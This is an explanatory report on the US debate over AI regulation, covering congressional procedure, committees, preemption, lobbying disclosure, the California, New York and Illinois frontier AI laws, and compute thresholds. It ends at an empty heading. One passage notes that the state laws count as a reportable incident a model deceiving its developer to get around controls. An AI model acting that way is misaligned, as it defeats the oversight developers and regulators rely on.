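# The political debate over AI regulation in Washington: think tanks, advocacy groups, companies and Congress

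## How Congress makes AI policy and who tries to influence it

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on advanced artificial intelligence. Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, as Bullis noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Meanwhile, states have passed laws and presidents have issued orders to federal agencies. Companies, unions, consumer organisations and think tanks (organisations that publish policy research and advise lawmakers) try to influence federal policy. So do safety groups, which are mainly concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

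Much of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. The companies that train them are called frontier developers, and many proposals apply the heaviest duties only to those with revenue above a certain amount.

### From draft to law

Many large bills begin as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did this in June 2026 with a broad AI framework. A safety group immediately complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July and proposed audits and transparency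 reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

An introduced bill goes to one or more committees, and most bills get no further. If the chair is interested, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

On 25 June 2026, the House Science, Space and Technology Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill writing into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing office within the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorised $20 million a year for CAISI. Obernolte, the sponsor, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because he could not yet say what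 the right figure was. The chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favoured more money but did not want to endanger the bill later on. The authorisation would only give permission to spend the money. Congress supplies the actual funds through separate appropriations bills (up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026).

At the same meeting, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, dropped an amendment on how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered it. So a unanimous committee vote can mean that members agree, or that they have postponed the parts they disagree on.

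After a bill clears committee, the majority party's leaders largely decide whether it gets time on the floor. In the House, a bill considered under the ordinary procedure passes by a simple majority. House members can force a vote against the leaders' wishes if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but they seldom manage it. Sponsors therefore put much of their effort into persuading those leaders. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI testing bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

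Bills are harder to pass in the Senate. Any senator can prolong debate on most bills, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a party with a bare majority needs votes from the other party. Senators can skip this procedure by unanimous consent, but a single objection defeats the attempt. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Once both chambers pass identical text, the president signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

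Because a bill can fail at so many points, sponsors try to attach their measures to must-pass bills, which Congress can hardly avoid passing, such as the annual defence bill or the bills that fund the government. An attached measure, or rider, needs no floor time of its own, and members who dislike it can't vote against it without also voting against soldiers' pay or government funding. The law that set up the national AI research initiative passed as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2021. The drawback is that a few senior negotiators settle the final text, often late and in private, and they can remove a rider as easily as they let it in.

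The Senate can also avoid the 60-vote rule through budget reconciliation, which allows certain tax and spending measures to pass by simple majority. Supporters of a pause on state AI laws tried to pass it this way in 2025 but failed.

### Which committees have a claim

No standing committee in either chamber has sole jurisdiction over AI. A bill's referral depends mostly on which agency it would empower and which area of law it would change. In the Senate, the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee has the broadest claim because it covers consumer protection, technology standards and the Commerce Department's science agencies. In the House, those subjects are split between Energy and Commerce, which handles most regulation of business, and Science, which handles research and standards. The Judiciary committees handle liability, copyright and criminal law, while Armed Services and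 Intelligence handle military and espionage questions. The Homeland Security committees have some jurisdiction over infrastructure, and the Senate's also covers the government's own use of AI.

Congressional committees' work on AI overlapped from the start. In one week of May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and a House Judiciary subcommittee held AI hearings, as Roll Call reported in *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). Bills in 2026 spread the work further. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) covered one that would put safety duties under the Commerce Department, one that would have the Energy Department test models, and one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Each agency involves a different set of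 committee chairs. A broad package may need the consent of several chairs, which is probably one reason sponsors break such packages up.

Several Democratic senators have proposed a new Senate committee on AI. In late September 2026, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. He argued that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology. Ruben Gallego of Arizona made the same request in a letter to Senate leaders. He wanted the committee to hold hearings on national security and to examine AI's effects on workers, children, privacy, elections and energy demand, among other things, according to the Office of Senator Gallego.

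After the midterm elections, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea in the Democrats' leadership contest. On 19 November he wrote to Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, and Senator Chris Van Hollen (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked the next majority leader to have a "day-one plan" for regulation and to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology.

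An AI committee's effect would depend largely on its power. Most select committees investigate and report, and leave writing bills to the standing committees, though the Senate's intelligence committee can send legislation to the floor. Hickenlooper wrote that an AI committee could "complement" the existing ones, which suggests it would only investigate and report, but he did not settle the point. Such a committee could build expertise and keep attention on AI, but a bill's sponsor would still have to satisfy Commerce, Judiciary and the other existing committees.

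### Federal law, state law and executive orders

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can decide how much states may regulate. It can also set a federal floor, a national minimum standard that lets states adopt stricter rules.

Suppose a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and a state law gave them 24. The state's rule would stand if the federal law were only a floor. Full preemption would override it and make the limit 72 hours everywhere. Some proposals fall in between. The Obernolte–Trahan bill, as Roll Call described it in September, would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, opposed preemption if the federal standard replacing state law was too weak. Preemption and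 the federal standard are hard to negotiate separately because how much a state gives up depends on what replaces its law.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, based on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. It can tell agencies what to study, buy or enforce, but it cannot appropriate money, create a new crime or, by itself, repeal a state law. A later president can easily revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. CAISI can also change with the administration. It was the AI Safety Institute under Biden and got its present name under Trump. Because no statute established it, a later administration could rename it again or close it, which is much of the reason for the House Science bill.

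Lau and colleagues report that leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with Trump on 29 September 2026. No statute backs the accord, so it binds companies less than a law would.

Lobbyists pay attention to these differences. They had spent more than a year concentrating on the White House when, in March 2026, the administration published a framework that lawmakers would have to carry out or could block. The work then began to move to Capitol Hill, according to Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). (K Street is the Washington address long associated with lobbying firms, and a common name for the trade.)

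### Who may do what, and what they must disclose

Federal law sorts the participants by legal form. The numbers in the nonprofit categories are sections of the tax code.

| Actor | What it may do | What it must make public |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Lobby without limit; run a political action committee (PAC) on voluntary gifts from staff and shareholders; give company money to super PACs unless it is a federal contractor; never give company money to a federal candidate | Quarterly lobbying reports, once its spending passes a threshold |
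| Trade association, usually a 501(c)(6) | Lobby without limit on behalf of member companies | Quarterly lobbying reports and an annual tax return; generally not what each member pays |
| Lobbying firm | Lobby for paying clients | Each client, the fees and the issues, every quarter |
| 501(c)(3) nonprofit, including most think tanks | Research, educate and lobby to a limited extent; take no part in election campaigns | An annual tax return, usually without donors' names; lobbying reports if it passes the threshold |
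| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Lobby without limit for its cause; campaign, if that is not its main activity | An annual tax return and any lobbying reports; certain election spending; usually not its donors |
| Super PAC | Raise and spend unlimited sums on elections; give nothing to candidates and not coordinate that spending with them | Its spending, and everyone who gives more than $200 in a year |

The lobbying reports list the total spent, the issues and bills, the lobbyists' names and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies, but they do not have to name the lawmakers a lobbyist met or state the client's position. The law also defines lobbyists narrowly. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying does not have to register, even if they spend the rest of that time advising registered lobbyists.

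Most think tanks have 501(c)(3) tax status, which lets donors deduct their gifts but limits how much the organisation can lobby. A charity that opts for the tax code's fixed formula may spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 in spending on lobbying and a declining share after that, with a cap of $1 million a year. But lobbying totals may leave out a report that changes a senator's mind, because the tax rules do not count nonpartisan research as lobbying, even when it takes a view on a bill. To qualify, the research must set out the facts fully and not directly urge readers to contact lawmakers.

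Organisations also combine these forms. A research charity may have a sister 501(c)(4) that lobbies and may also give money to a super PAC. The super PAC must name the 501(c)(4) as its donor, but the public may never learn who funded the 501(c)(4).

### What Congress has done since 2023

The current debate took shape in 2023. That May, the head of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he feared the technology could do significant harm to the world. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large corporations coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", Roll Call reported at the time. In June Schumer, then majority leader, announced a series of forums at which industry leaders and other experts would educate members. He also encouraged committee chairs to start drafting legislation with their Republican counterparts, according to Good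 Morning America (2023). He argued that AI was moving too fast for Congress to react only after problems appeared, as it usually did.

The Senate held nine of these forums behind closed doors between September and December 2023. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap that urged Congress to work towards at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left most of the regulatory questions to the committees. The House set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, chaired by Obernolte. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations and favoured an incremental approach, with existing agencies regulating AI in their own sectors. The two documents gave members a shared vocabulary but did not lead to a law on frontier models. The AI legislation that passed was narrower, such as the 2025 Take It Down Act against non-consensual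 intimate images, including AI-generated ones.

House committees were busier in the summer of 2026. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That week the House was preparing to vote on a bill about what data centres cost other electricity customers, and no vote on AI regulation was expected, according to St. George's *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026). The House passed the data-centre bill, which News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called "relatively toothless" and the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

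At the time, AI executives were publicly warning about their own products. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before but had no quick way to do it. The leadership was part of the obstacle. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies "can self-regulate", and Trump called the danger a "hoax". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw nothing close to a vote, according to Roll Call. Democrats had no single plan either. Days later, the House left earlier than planned and was not due back until after the midterms, McDaniel reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026).

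### Who controls Congress

Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets in January 2027, when Democrats take over both. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, including the eleven from the summer, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start again in committee.

Democrats have said that they want to move fast, and argue that the pace of AI development demands action (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026). They are planning many bills on AI systems and data centres (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026), but in late November Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Democrats will choose the committee chairs, call the hearings and decide what reaches the floor.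 Cantwell, who objects to a light-touch approach, would by custom be next in line to replace Ted Cruz of Texas as chair of Senate Commerce.

Hickenlooper said Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator votes. Trump remains president until January 2029, but he might not veto an AI bill. His position has shifted before, when he signed the September accord within weeks of calling the warnings a hoax. Even without a veto, a Democratic AI bill will need some Republican votes in the Senate unless it can pass through reconciliation.

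## How state bills on frontier AI, starting in California, shaped the national debate

While Congress held forums and wrote reports in 2023 and 2024, state legislators began drafting binding rules for frontier developers. California's legislature passed the first of these bills in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and a weaker successor became law a year later. New York and Illinois then adopted their own versions. Much of the text now before Congress comes from the states. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan used many of the same definitions in their federal draft.

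### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million. The 10²⁶ threshold came from Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above it.

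Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or help cause "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. None of the three state laws now on the books contains that ban.

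California's *SB 1047* would also have protected whistleblowers, created a Board of Frontier Models, and required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. The bill passed at the end of August 2024, and California stood to become the first state with standards for powerful models (Myrow, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, 2024).

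In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety group; Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic at first asked for changes, and Wiener made several. He replaced a planned regulatory division with the smaller board and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

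OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed to the bill. OpenAI argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Other critics worried about the bill's effect on developers who publish their models for anyone to download, since those developers can't control how people use the models.

Congress had no frontier AI bill of its own close to passing, but its members also took sides on California's, which is unusual for a state bill. In August 2024 eight House Democrats from California, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They argued that it focused on speculative catastrophes at the expense of present harms, relied on testing methods that were not ready, and would hurt open research. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it "well-intentioned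 but ill informed".

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost, because a small specialised model could be just as dangerous as a large one. He also complained that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting. He wrote that a California law might well be warranted if Congress failed to act.

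### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked three academics to propose something better: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. (Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.) Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

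The report's slogan was "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the approach addresses a dilemma about evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious risks. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the approach lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later.

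Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. After the report he added the transparency rules. In July the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended the bill to add more of the report's recommendations. Developers would have to disclose when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, and whether they could still shut it down in an emergency. To spare startups, the committee limited the definition of a large developer to companies with over $100 million in annual revenue.

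By September, according to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis (2025), the bill had lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030. Its revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, and the attorney general could no longer change by regulation which developers it covered. The committee's staff wrote that these changes addressed "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that the bill was weaker because the technology industry had lobbied. The two accounts are compatible, but neither ties a particular cut to a particular company.

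Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It uses the same 10²⁶ line, despite his earlier objection to selecting models by size. Large frontier developers must publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers below the revenue line have lighter duties, but they must still publish a basic transparency report when they release a frontier model and, like large developers, report serious safety incidents to the state. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standard for what these documents contain. A company can therefore comply with an undemanding plan, as long as it publishes and follows it.

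### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. AI-industry super PACs later spent heavily to defeat Bores when he ran for Congress. The version passed in June was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some models below the 10²⁶ line if their developer had spent more than $5 million producing them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

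Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session, and Hochul did so in December 2025. The amendments (S.8828) replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53. They removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It also required large developers to file ownership and business information with the state.

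Illinois moved much faster. Its SB 315 had been a placeholder titled "Business-Tech" since January 2025. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed a replacement text on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Republican leaders of both chambers had signed on as sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, as WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

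SB 315 brought back the outside audits that California had dropped. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises or take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

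The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own published plan. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but does not have to decide whether the plan is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The state requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, and does not license them.

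| | California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, and of some fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
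| Published safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | After serious harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

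### How one state's text became another's

An earlier Illinois General Assembly bill copied a sentence word for word from the findings at the start of California's SB 53, which warns that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A February 2026 bill with the same title as the final Illinois act proposed a public computing cloud called ILCompute, the counterpart of California's CalCompute (BillTrack50, 2026). SB 315 left out the cloud but kept the definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws share one core template.

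The same people and groups also brought ideas from one bill to the next. Wiener wrote both California bills, and Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. Encode also campaigned for the RAISE Act. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech proposed outside audits in *HB4705*, which combined frontier rules with child safety rules for chatbots. He then became the chief House sponsor of SB 315.

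A rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms if, among other conditions, it had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 315 contains no such shield. It doesn't let private citizens sue under it, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

The largest developers had reason to accept California's template, since they were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Anthropic endorsed that bill before it passed. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, but by December 2025 both it and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act, while still asking for a federal law. A company that has written a framework for California can use nearly the same document in New York and Illinois. Complying becomes more expensive when states define the covered companies differently. A bill in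 Michigan would cover any developer that had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any single model, regardless of how many operations were used in training. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance will get harder if five or ten more states write their own definitions. The foundation generally favours free markets, but it suggests SB 53, "even with all its flaws", as a possible model.

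Governors were open about wanting to influence the rest of the country. Hochul said that New York's law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged. Pritzker called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). In November 2026, Newsom announced further steps on mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

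Copying between states spread the rules that companies found acceptable. Within a year, three large states required companies to publish a plan and report serious incidents, but the ban on releasing dangerous models failed in both states that tried it. Later states also made some of the copied rules stricter. New York set a shorter deadline, and Illinois added audits.

### What reached the federal draft

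The Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft, called the Great American AI Act, came out about a week after SB 315 cleared the Illinois legislature. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared it with the three state laws. The draft's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer largely match those in the state laws, including the 10²⁶ threshold, which had also been in the Biden order that Trump revoked. Large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework, review it every year and announce important changes within 30 days. Illinois's act has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline. Each new frontier model would also need a transparency report.

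The sponsors changed some of the text. They chose California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents instead of the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. They also exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, who would have basic duties under the state laws, and left out the filings on company ownership.

The federal draft also changes what counts as a reportable incident. Under the state laws, most categories require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The draft drops that condition, so a developer might have to report a near miss. But the state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the draft does not.

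The draft's audit requirements are stricter than those in Illinois. Large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private auditor, within a year of enactment and then every six months. The auditor would judge whether the developer had followed the rules and whether its safeguards were adequate.

The federal draft's three-year preemption clause would probably have displaced much of the state legislation it borrowed from. Illinois's act instead lets a developer comply by following a federal law, if state officials find that law's rules on incident reports and audits substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal draft would probably meet that standard for audits, but its 15-day deadline for incident reports is hard to call equivalent to Illinois's 72-hour one.

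### Which models does the 10²⁶ line still reach?

All of these texts rely on the number of operations used in training, so it matters what counts towards the total. A common estimate is six operations for every active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses in processing a given piece of text) and every token, or word fragment, of training data. Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data:

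6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵

That is below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the developer then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, the total rises to 1.12 × 10²⁶. Illinois's act would cover this model because it counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". SB 53 has the same wording, and New York's amended act follows the same template. SB 1047 had no such wording. It set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, but only where the starting model was already above 10²⁶, so a developer could have argued that this model fell outside the bill.

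Even this broad way of counting leaves out many leading models. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

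The effect depends on whether a duty attaches to the company or to the model:

| Case | Published safety plan and, in Illinois, audits | Transparency and incident reports for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million; model above the line | Yes | Yes |
| Same company; another model below the line | The company still needs a plan, but the plan need not cover this model | No |
| Revenue below $500 million; model above the line | No | Yes |
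| Any revenue; every model below the line | No | No |

Anthropic most likely falls in the first two rows. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and "most" implies that at least one model crossed the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models did, and probably Opus 5.5. Training such a model counts even if the company never releases it. Anthropic would therefore still have to publish a framework and, under Illinois's act, have an auditor. These laws don't require transparency or incident reports for its smaller models. If one of them helped someone build a biological weapon, Illinois's act would only encourage Anthropic to report it. Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its new models, so little may change in practice, but its reports on models below the line are voluntary.

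The last row shows the larger gap. A company that trains its models with less computing power than the threshold has no obligations under these laws, however capable the models are. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones at the end of 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A firm that only fine-tunes another company's large model is probably exempt too, because Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model with computing power above the threshold.

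Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that fixed thresholds would catch a fast-growing number of models, with 103 to 306 exceeding 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 exceeding 10²⁶. But developers have since found ways to get more capability from each operation. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* points to methods such as distillation and synthetic training data, which use computation that the rules often don't count. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) had warned California's experts that numerical thresholds were especially likely to become obsolete.

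The obvious remedy is to lower the compute threshold, but on 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were at less than a tenth of that figure. Sacks's concern about cost is fair, but the $500 million revenue test in the state laws would still exempt small companies from the safety plans and audits. They would have to publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents.

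California can't quickly change the definitions in its frontier AI law. The California Department of Technology reviews them every year and took public comments for the first review until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. In Illinois, the first official report with suggested updates is not due until January 2029.

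Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, one criterion in the state's review is whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. The current compute threshold does badly on this criterion. Nesov first estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, then cut that figure sharply after the company's disclosure. Illinois doesn't require developers to include a model's training compute in their transparency reports, so a regulator may have to ask the developer whether the law applies.

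## The case for a light national framework that replaces state laws

Many investors, business groups and free-market think tanks want Congress to replace state laws with one light set of national rules. The most active investor is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which also opposed SB 1047. It owns stakes in AI startups, which it calls "Little Tech", and helps fund the super PAC Leading the Future. David Sacks, another venture investor, was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, supported the failed 2025 attempt to pause state AI laws.

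Supporters of a light national framework agree more about removing state laws than about what should replace them. Some want no new duties for developers, while others would accept modest federal ones in exchange for preemption.

### One national market

Supporters of a national framework argue that Congress should make the rules for AI development because the Constitution gives it power over interstate commerce. A developer trains one model and offers it in every state, so a state that regulates how developers build models affects users everywhere. Supporters say states should punish harmful uses within their borders.

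Perault (2025) made this case for a16z in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, which asked readers to imagine a messaging app that worked differently each time its user crossed a state line. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* adds that courts may strike down some state laws even if Congress does nothing, because they read Congress's power over interstate commerce as an implicit limit on the states (the "dormant Commerce Clause"). That limit may be weaker than it sounds, since in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

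Congress can preempt state laws whatever the courts decide. The case for doing so is strongest if the laws conflict or force companies to change their products nationwide. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has generally preempted state technology laws for three reasons: to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the rest, and to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. The last reason applies well to frontier AI.

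The worry about conflicting laws is less well supported, at least for now. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as harmonising with California's law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the market-oriented American Enterprise Institute, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can meet such requirements without selling a different model in each state.

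Supporters of preemption reply that frontier laws are only part of the problem. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that there are several patchworks of state laws, including one on algorithmic pricing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that states disagree about definitions and scope even on frontier AI. But raw counts of state laws exaggerate the conflict. *Patchwork or Consensus*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, counted 276 enacted state bills connected with AI, including budgets that fund AI research and bans on using AI to make child sexual abuse material.

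### The burden on small firms

Much of the cost of complying with a law is the same for every company, since someone has to read it, work out whether it applies and do the paperwork. If ten states each had an AI law that cost any developer $100,000 a year, the $1 million total would be 20% of revenue for a startup with $5 million in sales, but 0.01% for a company with $10 billion. Perault wrote that differing state laws have "the power to cripple Little Tech" because large platforms may have thousands of lawyers while some startups have none working full-time.

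Concern for small firms is a reason to oppose only laws that cover them, and the state frontier laws largely spare them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company's proposals are meant to slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, replies that these rules still affect startups that build on the largest models. The rules could affect them by delaying a model or making it more expensive, but a requirement to publish a safety plan probably wouldn't do much of either.

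The argument is stronger against rules on how companies use AI, for example in hiring, because those rules can apply to firms of any size. Yet a16z would let states keep regulating harmful uses, mainly through general laws such as those against fraud and discrimination. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from a16z, would also let states take the lead in some areas, including insurance and education. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so. The plan could therefore leave startups with many of the differing state rules that a16z complains about.

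Critics also question how much harm the state laws have done. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says he has seen no systematic evidence that they have materially slowed innovation (*A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*).

### Early rules and mistaken assumptions

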